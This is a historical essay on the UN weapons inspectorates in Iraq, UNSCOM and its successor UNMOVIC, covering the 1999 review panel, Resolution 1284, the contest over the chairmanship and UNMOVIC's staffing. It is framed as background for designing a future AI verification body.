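# UNMOVIC, the UN weapons inspectorate for Iraq (1999–2007): its redesign, its closure, and what a short mandate would cost an AI verification body

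## Why the Security Council replaced its first inspectors in Iraq, 1991–1998

The UN Security Council created the United Nations Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC) in December 1999 to check that Iraq had given up its chemical weapons, biological weapons and long-range missiles. UNMOVIC inspected Iraq from November 2002 until shortly before the US-led invasion of March 2003, and it closed in 2007. Its predecessor, the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), had done the same work from 1991 to 1998. By the end, UNSCOM had lost the backing of much of the Council, and Iraq would not let it back in. Much of UNMOVIC's design was a reaction to that failure. This history is also relevant to proposals for verifying international agreements on artificial intelligence, because the founders of a verification body will have to decide how long its mandate runs and who can end it.

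### The Council and its terms for Iraq

The Security Council has fifteen members, five of them permanent: China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. Under Chapter V of the United Nations Charter, a decision on anything beyond procedure needs nine votes and the agreement of all five permanent members, so any one of them can veto it. By long practice, an abstention does not count as a veto. Chapter VII gives the Council its strongest powers, which are to bind states whether or not they consent and to authorise force.

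The Council may also create subsidiary organs, which work for it and answer to it, under a Charter article quoted in the UN Security Council's *Subsidiary Organs*. A subsidiary organ needs no treaty or ratification, so it can start work within weeks. But it rests on a resolution, and the Council can abolish it with another.

Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990. The UN Security Council imposed a trade embargo, and a US-led coalition drove the Iraqi army out the following February. On 3 April 1991 the Council set the terms of the ceasefire in *Resolution 687*, with Cuba voting against and Ecuador and Yemen abstaining. Acting under Chapter VII, it required Iraq to accept the supervised destruction or removal of all its chemical and biological weapons, all its ballistic missiles with a range above 150 kilometres, and the plants that made them. Iraq had fifteen days to declare what it held. A special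 commission, which became UNSCOM, would inspect the declared sites and any others it chose. The head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) would be responsible for nuclear weapons, with UNSCOM's help.

Rolf Ekeus, the Swedish diplomat who chaired UNSCOM until 1997, later explained in SIPRI's *The United Nations Special Commission and the Iraq Action Team* why the Council did not give the work to the IAEA. He wrote that the agency's governing bodies could not adapt to coercive inspections. Entering sites Iraq had not declared also affected Iraq's sovereignty, and the Council wanted its own body to take political responsibility for that.

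The Council used its embargo to press Iraq to disarm. The ban on buying Iraqi goods, chiefly oil, would end once the Council had approved a compensation scheme for the war's victims and agreed that Iraq had met every disarmament demand. Any permanent member could block that agreement and keep the ban in place indefinitely, and Iraq would get no relief for meeting most of the demands but not all. In *Misunderestimated Arms Control* (2001), Paul Hatt, a British defence official who had served as an UNSCOM commissioner for about three years, argued that the Council should instead have lifted sanctions in steps, each tied to a specific Iraqi action.

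Resolution 687 set out two tasks. The first was disarmament, which meant finding, accounting for and destroying Iraq's existing weapons, and could in principle be finished. The second was ongoing monitoring, which had no natural end. It meant checking, for years afterwards, that Iraq did not rebuild the weapons with dual-use items, such as fermenters that can produce either animal feed or anthrax.

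In 1991, many Council members and inspectors expected UNSCOM to finish within about a year, according to *Observations and Lessons Learned*, the closing chapter of UNMOVIC's own history of the inspections. The Council had allowed forty-five days for Iraq to surrender its chemical and biological weapons and destroy its missiles. But destroying the chemical stocks alone took a dedicated team around three years, and Iraq did not accept the monitoring plan until November 1993.

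### What UNSCOM found and destroyed

In March 1998, UNSCOM reported that its inspectors had supervised the destruction of 48 operational long-range missiles, 38,537 filled and empty chemical munitions, 690 tonnes of chemical agent and more than 3,000 tonnes of the chemicals used to make it (UNSCOM 1998). According to Hatt, this was more than the 1991 bombing campaign had destroyed.

The 48 missiles were only those Iraq had declared. It had held back another 85, according to the Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2008), a research institute in California. In March 1992 Iraq admitted to the hidden missiles and to more than 24,000 undeclared chemical munitions, and said it had secretly destroyed them the previous summer. Destroying them in secret broke Resolution 687, which required supervision, and left UNSCOM digging up fragments to work out what had existed.

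The biological programme took longest to uncover, because Iraq denied for four years that it had ever made biological weapons. Jonathan Tucker, a former UNSCOM inspector, described some of the detective work in *Monitoring and Verification in a Noncooperative Environment* (1996). Iraq said that Al Hakam, a factory in the desert south-west of Baghdad, made animal feed and a bacterial pesticide. But the factory's drying equipment could produce particles too fine to settle on crops, and about the right size to stay airborne and lodge deep in the lungs. Iraq also named only ten scientists in what it called a defensive research programme. UNSCOM noticed that the list had senior officials and technicians but no middle managers, and eventually identified more than 150 people.

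Faced with evidence like this, Iraq admitted on 1 July 1995 to an offensive biological programme, though not to producing weapons. Five weeks later Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and the former director of the weapons programmes, defected to Jordan. Iraqi officials then took inspectors to Kamel's farm, where they found hundreds of thousands of pages of documents, and Iraq conceded that it had filled 25 missile warheads and 157 bombs with biological agents. UNSCOM blew up Al Hakam in June 1996.

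The affair vindicated UNSCOM's suspicions but also embarrassed it, because it had to revise favourable conclusions it had already reported to the Council. The *Letter dated 27 January 1999 from the Permanent Representatives* of Slovenia and the Netherlands (Türk and van Walsum, 1999) transmitted UNSCOM's final accounting. In that accounting, UNSCOM acknowledged that Iraq had substantially misled it for four years, partly because UNSCOM had taken Iraqi declarations at face value. After 1995 it wanted documents or physical remains to support every claim. Iraq replied that it had no such documents, which was sometimes demonstrably false.

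The unresolved disarmament issues were gaps between what Iraq was thought to have had and what it could show it had destroyed. One concerned 550 artillery shells filled with mustard agent, which Iraq said it had lost after the war. Iraq said the agent would have decayed anyway. Inspectors then recovered a dozen mustard shells from an old depot and found that the agent was still 94 to 97 per cent pure after seven years.

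Scott Ritter, a former UNSCOM inspector, thought such gaps had come to matter too much. In *The Case for Iraq's Qualitative Disarmament* (2000), he argued that by 1997 Iraq had no meaningful quantity of chemical or biological agent and no unmonitored means of making more. A few hundred mustard shells were of little military use, since a serious attack would take thousands. UNSCOM answered that Iraq controlled the evidence and had lied about it before, so the burden of proof had to stay on Iraq. That was reasonable, but Iraq might have been unable to meet it even if it had told the truth, because it could not produce records that no longer existed. Ritter's argument held only while monitors stayed in the country.

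### How UNSCOM was put together

UNSCOM's weaknesses began with its reliance on staff lent by governments. In 1998 its New York office had just over sixty people, according to UNMOVIC's *Compendium of Iraq's Proscribed Weapons Programmes* (2007). About twenty held UN contracts, and the rest were more than forty experts whom governments had lent and continued to pay. There was little alternative in 1991, because the UN employed hardly anyone who understood nerve agents or missile engines, while a few national defence laboratories employed people who did. Seconded staff enabled UNSCOM to enter Iraq by June 1991, and in the early years many governments sent their best people.

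Governments later sent less experienced inspectors. Most inspectors joined only one or two missions, and newcomers spent much of their time learning about the sites and the people involved. UNMOVIC also conceded that it was sometimes hard to show that seconded experts answered to UNSCOM alone. Tucker, who had worked alongside them, wrote that inspectors had orders to take no instructions from governments, but that national interests still influenced many of them, perhaps unconsciously.

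The second weakness was funding. The Secretary-General had proposed charging all UN members for UNSCOM, but not all of them supported this, and the Council decided that Iraq should pay out of oil sales under UN control. By declining to sell any oil on those terms until 1996, Iraq withheld UNSCOM's intended income for more than five years. UNSCOM therefore had no approved budget. It relied on frozen Iraqi assets and on donations, which its chairman spent a good deal of time soliciting, and had spent close to $120 million from these sources by October 1996. That month Ekeus warned the Council that without oil money UNSCOM would have to begin shutting down its work in Iraq in January. The oil arrangement took effect at the end of the year, and UNSCOM received 0.8 per cent of the proceeds.

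UNSCOM had no budget, so it had to borrow its equipment. Governments supplied helicopters, computers, secure radios and laboratory analysis, and the detection equipment usually came with operators from the same country. The UN leased a barely airworthy plane from the Romanian state airline for its first flights into Iraq, until Germany lent military transports in August 1991. The United States lent a U-2 surveillance aircraft, and UNSCOM chose where it took photographs. UNSCOM sent its samples to national laboratories, in several cases to only one, and gave Iraq no share of them, so when Iraq disputed a result, there was often no second test to settle it.

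The first inspectors received little training. UNMOVIC's two accounts differ slightly on how much. In one, chief inspectors trained for three days in Bahrain and everyone else learned on the job, while in the other, teams trained for between a few days and a week.

Finally, the same few experts in New York planned the inspections, often led them, and then assessed the results. This gave them the advantage of knowing the sites first-hand. But after 1994 the pace of inspections left them little time to absorb outside information or analyse anything in depth, and no separate group checked their judgement. UNMOVIC later hired its own staff, bought its own equipment and separated inspection from analysis.

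None of this stopped UNSCOM from finding weapons. It did leave UNSCOM badly placed to answer anyone who accused it of working for Washington.

### How the Council's support gave way

UNSCOM could enter a building only if Iraq believed that the Security Council would punish a refusal, and that belief weakened over time. The Arms Control Association's chronology *Iraq* dates the first visible sign of this to July 1992, when Iraq kept inspectors out of its agriculture ministry for three weeks. The United States threatened force, but the Council did not. As reports of civilian suffering under sanctions accumulated and the cost to Iraq's former trading partners grew, China, France and Russia became steadily less willing to enforce the inspections or the embargo.

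In March 1997 US Secretary of State Madeleine Albright announced that the US opposed lifting sanctions automatically once Iraq had disarmed, and implied that it would keep them while Saddam Hussein ruled. This contradicted Resolution 687 and removed Iraq's main reason to cooperate. UNSCOM had no say over sanctions, so it is hard to blame the inspectors for the consequences.

UNSCOM's own methods also caused friction. After Iraq admitted in 1995 to organised concealment, the inspectors began looking for those responsible. In March 1997 they searched 17 sites, most of which belonged to the Special Republican Guard and the security services, the same forces that protected Saddam Hussein and kept him in power. Richard Butler, an Australian diplomat, took over from Ekeus that July. Hatt, who admired UNSCOM, thought that under its new leadership it sometimes seemed to want to solve all of Iraq's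 problems, not only the weapons.

In October 1997 five Council members, including China, France and Russia, abstained on a resolution demanding Iraqi cooperation. Within days Iraq ordered the American inspectors out. Russia negotiated their return, and in February 1998 the UN Secretary-General, Kofi Annan, secured access to the presidential sites under special procedures, but neither deal lasted. Iraq stopped inspections on 5 August and monitoring on 31 October. It agreed to resume cooperation in mid-November, when US and British air strikes were imminent.

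In December Butler reported to the Council that Iraq was still not complying. On 16 December he withdrew the inspectors, and hours later the United States and Britain began three days of bombing, Operation Desert Fox. Ritter pointed out that the two governments used UNSCOM's report as their justification before the Council had discussed it or authorised the attack. Several Council members condemned the bombing. Iraq declared the inspections finished and refused to let UNSCOM return.

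### The intelligence allegations

Three weeks later, UNSCOM was accused of having served as cover for American spying. Its inspectors had the right to go anywhere in Iraq, but they needed intelligence to know where to look, and the Council had asked governments to supply it. The dispute was over what information had gone from UNSCOM to governments.

As Arms Control Today reported in *UN Creates New Panel to Review Iraqi Disarmament*, the Clinton administration confirmed that, at UNSCOM's request, it had installed equipment in Iraq to intercept the security services' coded radio traffic. According to the *Washington Post*, the administration gave Butler and his American deputy the portions about weapons and kept the rest. Officials blamed Iraq, because the same units guarded both the weapons and the regime.

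On 6 January 1999 the *Washington Post* and the *Boston Globe*, citing sources in Annan's office, reported that material gathered in this way had helped the United States choose its targets in December. On 2 March the *Post*, citing unnamed US officials, described a second operation. According to Springer's summary in *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime*, American technicians had hidden antennas in the equipment that relayed pictures from UNSCOM's monitoring cameras, and used them to listen to Iraqi military commanders. On this account, UNSCOM did not know about the eavesdropping, which had nothing to do with banned weapons.

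RFE/RL's *Iraq* (1999) quotes Butler's denial to reporters: "Are we spies? Absolutely not!" According to the United Nations' *Secretary-General Replies to 'Washington Post' Story on UNSCOM Assisting United States Intelligence* (1999), Annan's spokesman said on 6 January that the Secretary-General had only rumours and no evidence of any kind, and that UNSCOM was the Council's responsibility, not Annan's. In January the United States denied misusing the inspections, and in March it declined to comment on the hidden antennas. Annan, Butler and Ekeus all said they had not known of any such operation.

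The United States admitted that it had collected signals through an inspection body that belonged to all fifteen Council members, and had kept what it wanted for itself. It had then bombed Iraq. Even if the intercepts guided no bombs, the admission was damaging because Iraq could now cite it when calling the inspectors spies.

Russia wanted UNSCOM abolished. With France and China, it favoured lifting sanctions and relying on monitoring to prevent rearmament, while the United States and Britain insisted on complete disarmament first. Iraq said it would discuss the return of monitors only after sanctions were lifted. On 30 January 1999 the Council referred the problem to a review panel chaired by the Brazilian ambassador Celso Amorim, and five days later Butler announced that he would not seek another term.

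## The 1999 review panel and Resolution 1284

Canada had suggested the review, according to Arms Control Today, and Amorim chaired all three panels the Council set up. One examined disarmament and monitoring, another the humanitarian situation in Iraq, and the third the people and property missing from Kuwait since the 1990 invasion. The Council wanted the disarmament panel to recommend how to restart effective inspections. Fourteen of the panel's twenty members came from UNSCOM or the IAEA, as Springer noted, so it was unlikely to reject UNSCOM's work.

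### What the panel proposed

The panel met for eleven days in February and March. Its report, *Letter Dated 27 March 1999, from the Chairman of the Panels Established* (Amorim, 1999), credited UNSCOM with accounting for 817 of the 819 long-range missiles that Iraq had imported, and with supervising or certifying the destruction of more than 88,000 chemical munitions. The IAEA had no indication that Iraq possessed nuclear weapons or any practical means of producing the material for them. The panel concluded that, although important elements remained unresolved, "the bulk of Iraq's proscribed weapons programmes has been eliminated". It added that the existing procedures might have reached diminishing returns.

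Iraq had still not accounted for 500 bombs or for seven missiles it had built itself, and UNSCOM had not accepted Iraq's account of its biological programme. The panel warned that Iraq still had the knowledge and the dual-use equipment to make biological agents quickly and in volume. Members disagreed about how much these gaps mattered. In *Personal remarks by the Chairman of the Iraqi panels*, Amorim (1999) told the Council that members had not tried to agree on a list of open issues, and that he thought trying would have been unproductive.

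The panel's main proposal was to merge disarmament and monitoring, which UNSCOM had run separately. When UNSCOM designed its monitoring system in 1994, it expected Iraq to declare and surrender all its weapons first, so it left the search for hidden weapons to other teams. Iraq never made the full declaration. The panel proposed a "reinforced" system of ongoing monitoring, designed on the assumption that Iraq knew how to make the weapons and might still have some of the materials. The same inspections, samples, overflights and interviews would serve both purposes, so an inspector checking what a factory made in 1999 could also ask what it had made in 1990. The IAEA already worked roughly this way.

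The reinforced system needed no new legal powers. The monitoring plan that the Council approved in Resolution 715 of 1991 already allowed full access to sites, people and documents, and UNSCOM had never fully used it. Inspections would become more frequent and more intrusive, but Iraq's obligations would stay the same.

The merger also offered the Council a way around its dispute over whether Iraq's disarmament had to be complete before monitoring took over. Under the panel's scheme, inspectors could begin monitoring as soon as they returned, while still pursuing the unresolved disarmament questions. The panel thought complete verification might be unattainable and left the Council to decide, as a matter of policy, how much uncertainty to accept.

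The panel did not ask the Council to abolish UNSCOM. It discussed a "renovated" UNSCOM with "a clear United Nations identity", and most of its detailed suggestions answered a complaint about the old one:

- Staff would be international civil servants under Article 100 of the UN Charter, which forbids UN employees to take instructions from any government. The organisation would rely less on seconded experts.
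- It would have more laboratory capacity of its own and a long-term, independent source of money.
- Inspectors would receive cultural as well as technical training.
- Governments could give it intelligence but would get none back.
- A commission of technical experts, diplomats and UN officials would meet at least every three months to oversee the work, and might hear Iraq's complaints about inspections.

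None of this gave Iraq a reason to let inspectors in. The panel admitted that the reinforced system would be more intrusive than the old one, and that no system could work without Iraqi acceptance. How to obtain that acceptance was, in its words, "the fundamental question before the Security Council". Amorim said that any inducement would have to come from elsewhere, and suggested looking at the links between the three panels' reports. In practice, the inducement meant relief from sanctions.

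### Nine months of negotiation

Council members had been arguing over sanctions since before the panels met. On 13 January France had proposed lifting the oil embargo at once and replacing UNSCOM with a body that would guard against future weapons programmes rather than document past ones. The United States refused, according to *Analysis of Security Council Resolution 1284 (17 December, 1999)* (1999), a briefing by the Campaign Against Sanctions on Iraq, a group at Cambridge University. Britain and the Netherlands then drafted a stricter alternative.

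By June the Anglo-Dutch draft had nine co-sponsors on the Council, as Albright and Hinderstein (1999) reported in *Reestablishing UN Security Council Weapons Inspections in Iraq*. That was enough to pass it, but Russia, China and France opposed it and could veto it. They submitted their own draft the same month. From September the five permanent members negotiated among themselves, which annoyed the other ten members.

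Albright and Hinderstein, two analysts at a Washington research institute, obtained the draft of 10 November. It required Iraq to have "cooperated fully" for 180 days before sanctions could be suspended for 100 days. The final text required Iraq to have "cooperated in all respects" for 120 days, in return for a 120-day suspension. Russia had insisted on removing the word "full". Its ambassador, Sergey Lavrov, told the Security Council that this was because a supposed lack of full cooperation had been the pretext for the bombing in December 1998 (verbatim record of the UN Security Council's *4084th Meeting*, 1999).

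Cooperating "fully" seems little different from cooperating "in all respects." Under a second, more important change, the chairman's assessment of Iraq would consider "progress" on the disarmament tasks, which Lavrov took to mean that Iraq could earn a suspension of sanctions before completing them. The negotiators also dropped a clause that would have explicitly allowed the new body to employ UNSCOM staff, according to the Arms Control Association's *Security Council Replaces UNSCOM; Paves Way for Inspections, Sanctions Relief*.

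Britain had reasons to force a vote in December. It held the Council's presidency that month, and in January five non-permanent members would be replaced by countries that the Campaign Against Sanctions on Iraq considered less sympathetic to the American position. The anniversary of the bombing was also approaching, and no UNSCOM inspector had worked in Iraq since the bombing.

### What the Council adopted

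The Council adopted *Resolution 1284 (1999)* on 17 December. The resolution's first twelve paragraphs deal with inspections. In paragraph 1 the Council, acting under Chapter VII, created UNMOVIC as a subsidiary organ to replace UNSCOM. Paragraph 2 gave UNMOVIC all of UNSCOM's responsibilities for chemical weapons, biological weapons and missiles. UNMOVIC would also run the reinforced monitoring system and use it to address the unresolved disarmament issues. Paragraph 3 left the nuclear work with the IAEA.

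Paragraph 4 required Iraq to give UNMOVIC "immediate, unconditional and unrestricted access" to any areas, facilities, equipment, records and means of transport that it wished to inspect. UNMOVIC could also interview any official or other person under the Iraqi government's authority. Paragraph 11 transferred to UNMOVIC the assets, liabilities, archives and legal immunities of UNSCOM, and its part in existing agreements between the UN and Iraq. These included Annan's February 1998 deal on the presidential sites, so the special procedures for inspecting those sites survived.

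The Council made its main changes in paragraphs 5 to 7 of the resolution. The Secretary-General would appoint UNMOVIC's Executive Chairman, subject to the Council's approval. He would also appoint a College of Commissioners, experts who would advise the chairman on significant policy decisions and on written reports to the Council. The College's role was only advisory, although *Development of UK strategy and options, September to November 2002*, from Britain's official Iraq Inquiry, describes it as controlling UNMOVIC.

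The chairman then had to submit an organisational plan for the Council's approval. Under paragraph 6, UNMOVIC's staff would be international civil servants under Article 100 of the UN Charter, drawn from the broadest possible range of countries and given technical and cultural training. The Council told the chairman to adopt the panel's other recommendations "as appropriate", but left the rule on one-way intelligence out of the resolution. The Campaign Against Sanctions on Iraq thought this omission would do nothing to improve Iraq's view of UNMOVIC.

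Paragraph 7 required a work programme, again for the Council's approval, setting out the "key remaining disarmament tasks". Iraq's obligations under each task had to be "clearly defined and precise". This answered the complaint that UNSCOM could always find another question to ask. But a precise list could also restrict the inspectors if they discovered something unexpected. Albright and Hinderstein had pointed out that the November draft left open whether Iraq would have to answer questions outside the approved programme. The final text left this open too.

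Paragraph 9 made Iraq liable for UNMOVIC's costs, and paragraph 12 required a report to the Council every three months. The next two parts of the resolution covered Kuwaiti claims and humanitarian relief. In the last part, the Council said it intended to suspend its bans on civilian trade with Iraq if UNMOVIC and the IAEA both reported that Iraq had cooperated in all respects for the required period. The arms embargo and the controls on dual-use items would remain.

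| Step | Time limit | Counted from | Paragraph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secretary-General appoints the chairman | 30 days | Adoption of the resolution | 5 |
| Chairman submits the organisational plan | 45 days | The chairman's appointment | 6 |
| UNMOVIC and the IAEA draw up work programmes | 60 days | The date by which both have started work in Iraq | 7 |
| UNMOVIC and the IAEA report that monitoring is fully operational | None | – | 33 |
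| Iraq cooperates "in all respects" | 120 days | The Council's receipt of both reports on monitoring | 33 |
| Sanctions stay suspended | 120 days, renewable | The Council's decision to suspend | 33 |
| Suspension ends if the chairman or the IAEA's head reports non-cooperation | Fifth working day | The report | 35 |
| Council considers a suspension | 12 months | Adoption, provided Iraq has met the conditions | 39 |

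The Campaign Against Sanctions on Iraq added the first three limits to the 120 days of cooperation and concluded that Iraq might wait 255 days for a suspension. The wait could be much longer, because the Council set no deadline for inspectors to enter Iraq, for its own approval of the work programme, or for UNMOVIC to get monitoring fully running. The Council also had to agree on financial controls before any suspension could start. Albright and Hinderstein had estimated a wait of at least ten months under the November draft, and thought it could run well beyond a year.

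The voting rules favoured keeping sanctions. Suspending them took a new Council decision, as did each renewal, and any permanent member could veto either. But sanctions could return without a vote. If the chairman reported that Iraq was not cooperating in all respects, the suspension would lapse on the fifth working day unless the Council decided otherwise, and any permanent member could veto that decision too. The chairman could therefore bring sanctions back with a negative report, which helps to explain why Russia and China cared so much about who held the post and who supervised it.

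The Council did not give UNMOVIC an expiry date. The twelve-month limit in paragraph 39 applied only to considering a suspension, and the 120-day periods only to sanctions. UNMOVIC would exist until the Council voted to end it, as it had just ended UNSCOM, and any permanent member could veto such a decision. It could therefore outlast a long Iraqi refusal without the Council having to renew its mandate.

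### The vote

Eleven members voted in favour and none against, while China, France, Malaysia and Russia abstained. The United Nations press release *Security Council Establishes New Monitoring Commission for Iraq Adopting Resolution 1284 (1999)* (1999) summarises the debate, including their reasons for abstaining.

Lavrov blamed the year's deadlock on the American and British bombing and on UNSCOM's "biased" report. He said that Russia had let the resolution through because the sponsors had accepted serious changes, but that it would not feel obliged to go along with any attempt to impose it by force. Qin Huasun, the Chinese ambassador, accused UNSCOM of deceiving the Council and demanded "absolute control" over its successor. He also wanted sanctions suspended automatically after a favourable report, and asked why Iraq would cooperate otherwise.

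France objected that Iraq had to accept inspectors without knowing what financial controls would follow, and that the test for suspending sanctions was ambiguous. Its foreign minister, Hubert Védrine, said the next day that some countries might go on claiming forever that Iraq had not cooperated. Malaysia wanted a timetable for lifting sanctions altogether and regretted that the Council had declined to hear Iraq before voting.

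Jeremy Greenstock, the British ambassador, replied that a resolution designed to win Iraq's acceptance would have meant abandoning all the previous ones. Britain thought it had set out clear, logical steps for Iraq to escape sanctions. The American delegate, Peter Burleigh, said the resolution neither raised nor lowered the standard for disarmament.

The ambiguity that worried France surfaced the same day. In a fact sheet reprinted in Disarmament Diplomacy's *A Year After US-UK Bombing of Iraq, Security Council Adopts New Resolution* (1999), the US government said sanctions would not change unless Iraq "fulfills key disarmament tasks". Russia and France thought progress on the tasks was enough. Each side could cite the text. Paragraph 33 refers to Iraq's cooperation "in fulfilling the work programmes", while paragraph 34 requires the chairman to consider the "progress made in completing the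 tasks". The negotiators reached agreement partly by leaving this point unsettled, and they would have had to argue it again as soon as Iraq began to cooperate.

### Did the Council restrain the wrong party?

Some supporters of tough inspections thought the compromise had gone too far. The Washington Institute, an American think tank, argued in a policy report that the emphasis was now on "supervising the executive chairman rather than controlling Iraq". UNSCOM had decided for itself how to apply the Council's broad guidelines, but UNMOVIC's chairman needed the Council's approval for his appointment, organisational plan and work programme, and had to consult the College on his reports. The institute concluded that UNMOVIC could succeed only if the political climate in the Council was favourable.

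Peter van Walsum, the Dutch ambassador, had helped to start the drafting and voted for the resolution, but he shared some of these worries. He told the Council that the complex organisation could lead to micromanagement and paralysis. He also said that "rarely had so many concessions been so unrewarded", since three permanent members had abstained anyway.

The case for the concessions was that UNSCOM's independence had not helped it once the Council divided. Inspectors could not return unless Iraq accepted them, and Iraq had little reason to do so while three permanent members took its side. Albright and Hinderstein wrote that Iraq was more likely to comply if the Council was united. Brazil called the text close to the best possible result, given how deeply the members differed. Namibia voted in favour but doubted that a divided Council could implement the resolution.

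Van Walsum did not believe unity would have made much difference. Iraq had shown no sign of cooperating unless the Council lifted sanctions unconditionally, which no member was prepared to do. His view got a partial test the following April, when the Council unanimously approved UNMOVIC's organisational plan. Two days later Tariq Aziz, Iraq's deputy prime minister, said the decision "means nothing to us", according to Agence France-Presse's *Iraq Rejects Resumption* (2000).

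That episode suggests that agreement about how to run UNMOVIC was not enough to change Iraq's position. It is weaker evidence about what a Council united on sanctions might have achieved, because the members never agreed on sanctions. The critics were right that the Council had added several controls on the chairman and almost none on Iraq. But Iraq was already required to give inspectors unrestricted access. The Council was unwilling to insist on that access, and giving the chairman more freedom would not have changed that.

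### Why Iraq refused

Iraq had rejected the British draft before the vote. According to RFE/RL, Aziz complained in a letter to Annan in early December 1999 that the draft rewrote the Council's earlier resolutions after Iraq had met its basic commitments. The day after the vote, he called the suspension of sanctions "trickery" that came with "complicated, long and vague conditions". He also objected that the Council had ignored the no-fly zones, the areas of Iraq that American and British aircraft patrolled without Council authorisation. In February 2000, Vice-President Taha Yassin Ramadan said that Iraq would not admit "spies" under cover of inspection, according to Rice's *Iraq Again Rejects 1284 While Pressures Build on Sanctions*.

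Some of these complaints had substance. Lauria (2000), a correspondent who reviewed the resolution's first year, reported Iraq's objection that it had to let the inspectors in before it could learn what they would demand. Paragraph 7 of the resolution did set that order. Even if Iraq cooperated, it might have earned only 120 days of normal trade at a time, because Resolution 687's conditions for permanently lifting sanctions still applied. Iraq also feared that the United States meant to control Iraq's finances even after sanctions ended, according to an article in the archive of Global Policy Forum, a group that followed the UN's work.

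According to the Iraq Inquiry, Iraq apparently also hoped that the Council would suspend sanctions, or that they would erode, without its having to do much. The resolution made waiting easier. Its most immediate benefit to Iraq, the removal of the limit of about $5.2 billion on oil sales every six months, did not depend on inspections. The Council had good humanitarian grounds for removing the limit, and the money still went into an account under UN control. But Iraq could now refuse the inspectors and still sell as much oil as it could produce.

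Iraq refused the offer at first. By December 2000, Lauria reported, Baghdad's airport had reopened to humanitarian flights, some governments had restored diplomatic ties, and Iraq was pressing its oil customers to pay a surcharge directly to Baghdad. UNMOVIC had a chairman, a plan and trained inspectors, but could not send them into Iraq. Iraq did not accept until September 2002, when the United States was openly threatening to invade.

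## How UNMOVIC was staffed, funded and governed, 2000–2002

UNMOVIC spent almost three years preparing for inspections that Iraq refused to allow. Between January 2000 and November 2002 it acquired a chairman, a headquarters staff, an advisory board and a list of more than 250 trained experts it could call up. Most of its arrangements were meant to correct a particular weakness of UNSCOM, but they also had drawbacks, some of which became apparent only when inspectors entered Iraq.

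### The contest for chairman

Annan had thirty days to find an Executive Chairman the Council would approve. He consulted its members about 25 names and found no consensus on any of them, as Arms Control Today reported in *UN Security Council Says 'No' to Ekeus*. Ekeus, then Sweden's ambassador to the United States, told Scoblic and Rice in *Shifting Priorities* (2000) that only one government had proposed a candidate of its own. He thought nobody wanted the job because it was so difficult.

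On 17 January 2000 Annan nominated Ekeus to head UNMOVIC. According to Ekeus, who had asked him not to, Annan wanted to show that the new organisation would be no weaker than UNSCOM. The United States, which held the Council's presidency, gave members 24 hours to object. Lavrov objected that evening, according to CBS News, and China and France also opposed the choice. Qin said that a candidate from a developing country might be better placed to persuade Iraq to cooperate. Aziz accused Ekeus of deliberately prolonging sanctions and of letting inspectors spy on Baghdad.

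American officials complained that this amounted to an "Iraqi veto" and kept supporting Ekeus for another week. Iraq had no vote, but nobody could inspect the country without its consent, so Council members had some reason to ask whether Iraq would deal with the new chairman at all.

The Council's members settled on Hans Blix, another Swedish diplomat, who had run the IAEA from 1981 to 1997. Annan (2000) wrote in his letter recommending Blix that the members all held Ekeus in the highest esteem but had not reached consensus on him. According to an article in Global Policy Forum's archive, Annan telephoned Blix, who was on holiday in Antarctica. The Council approved the appointment on 27 January, and Blix started work on 1 March.

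Blix knew the subject well from overseeing the nuclear inspections in Iraq after 1991, and he had not belonged to UNSCOM. But under him the IAEA had inspected Iraq every year before the 1991 war without noticing a crash programme to build nuclear weapons. It had since strengthened its methods. Richard Holbrooke, the American ambassador, said he was announcing the choice on behalf of "a united council". Iraq's representative replied that a new chairman, "devil or angel", would not change much.

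### The organisational plan

Blix had 45 days to draw up a plan for the organisation and took 36. In UNMOVIC's *Organizational plan for the United Nations Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission* (2000), he proposed four divisions and an administrative service:

- Planning and Operations would choose the sites, carry out the inspections and run a centre in Baghdad.
- Analysis and Assessment would interpret the results and draft the reports to the Council.
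- Information would keep the databases and archives, track Iraq's imports and receive intelligence.
- Technical Support and Training would provide equipment, transport, laboratory services and courses.

An official in Blix's office would look for weaknesses in how UNMOVIC worked and report them to him. Blix also promised to keep the organisation "lean". The plan assumed that Iraq would accept Resolution 1284, but he would recruit only a core staff in New York until inspections were in prospect.

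The Council approved the plan on 13 April, a week after receiving it, according to UNMOVIC's *First quarterly report of the Executive Chairman* (2000). The next day, in a letter to Annan quoted by Rice (2000) in *UN Security Council Approves UNMOVIC Plan*, Lavrov complained that the plan lacked "a significant political component" that would help to avoid conflict with Iraq. Russia's support would depend on what UNMOVIC proposed later. Rice noted that Blix had worded the plan carefully and had written little about the remaining disarmament tasks or the conduct of inspections. Council members had approved UNMOVIC's organisational structure while still disagreeing about what Iraq had to do.

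### UN employees instead of seconded experts

Blix planned for the UN, rather than national governments, to employ and pay almost all the staff. Article 100 of the UN Charter would then bar these employees from taking instructions from governments, and bar governments from trying to influence them. UNMOVIC could accept experts provided free of charge only in special circumstances and with Blix's express approval. In practice it borrowed a few specialists, such as medical and communications staff. The verification expert Trevor Findlay wrote in Arms Control Today's *Looking Back* that the move to UN-employed staff was partly meant to stop governments planting intelligence agents in inspection teams.

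Ekeus did not accept that this made UNMOVIC more of a UN body. He said UNSCOM's experts had signed contracts with him that imposed the same obligations that other UN field staff had. The Council had borrowed them because it wanted an efficient operation without a permanent bureaucracy. Their formal duty of loyalty was indeed much the same. But a ministry or defence laboratory still paid each inspector's salary, and the inspector would normally go back there, so it was hard to convince Iraq or Russia that the arrangement made no difference.

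Governments still had a role in recruitment under the new contracts. In March 2000 and again in November, Blix wrote to every UN member state asking for help in finding candidates. A government could still suggest an informant, and a UN contract could not prevent an employee from talking to people at home. But the reform gave Blix the final choice of staff and the option of not renewing a contract. It also stopped governments from paying the inspectors, which had been the most obvious ground for suspicion.

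The main drawback was the time it took UNMOVIC to find, hire and train its own staff, since governments had supplied UNSCOM with people who already knew the work. In UNMOVIC's *Fourth quarterly report of the Executive Chairman* (2001), Blix told the Council that doing without large contributions from governments had meant "very considerable efforts" in recruitment and training. In December 2000, a year after the Council had created UNMOVIC, he expected to have 72 trained inspectors on call. UN officials put this at between a third and a half of the number needed, according to Al Bawaba's *UN* (2000). If Iraq had agreed to inspections that winter, UNMOVIC could have begun work, but not at full strength.

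UNMOVIC also lost much of UNSCOM's experience. According to Ekeus, some people advised Blix to take none of UNSCOM's staff. Blix let the staff apply, in competition with everyone else. UNMOVIC estimated in the Compendium, its history of the inspections, that it had kept "perhaps around one third" of UNSCOM's experienced staff.

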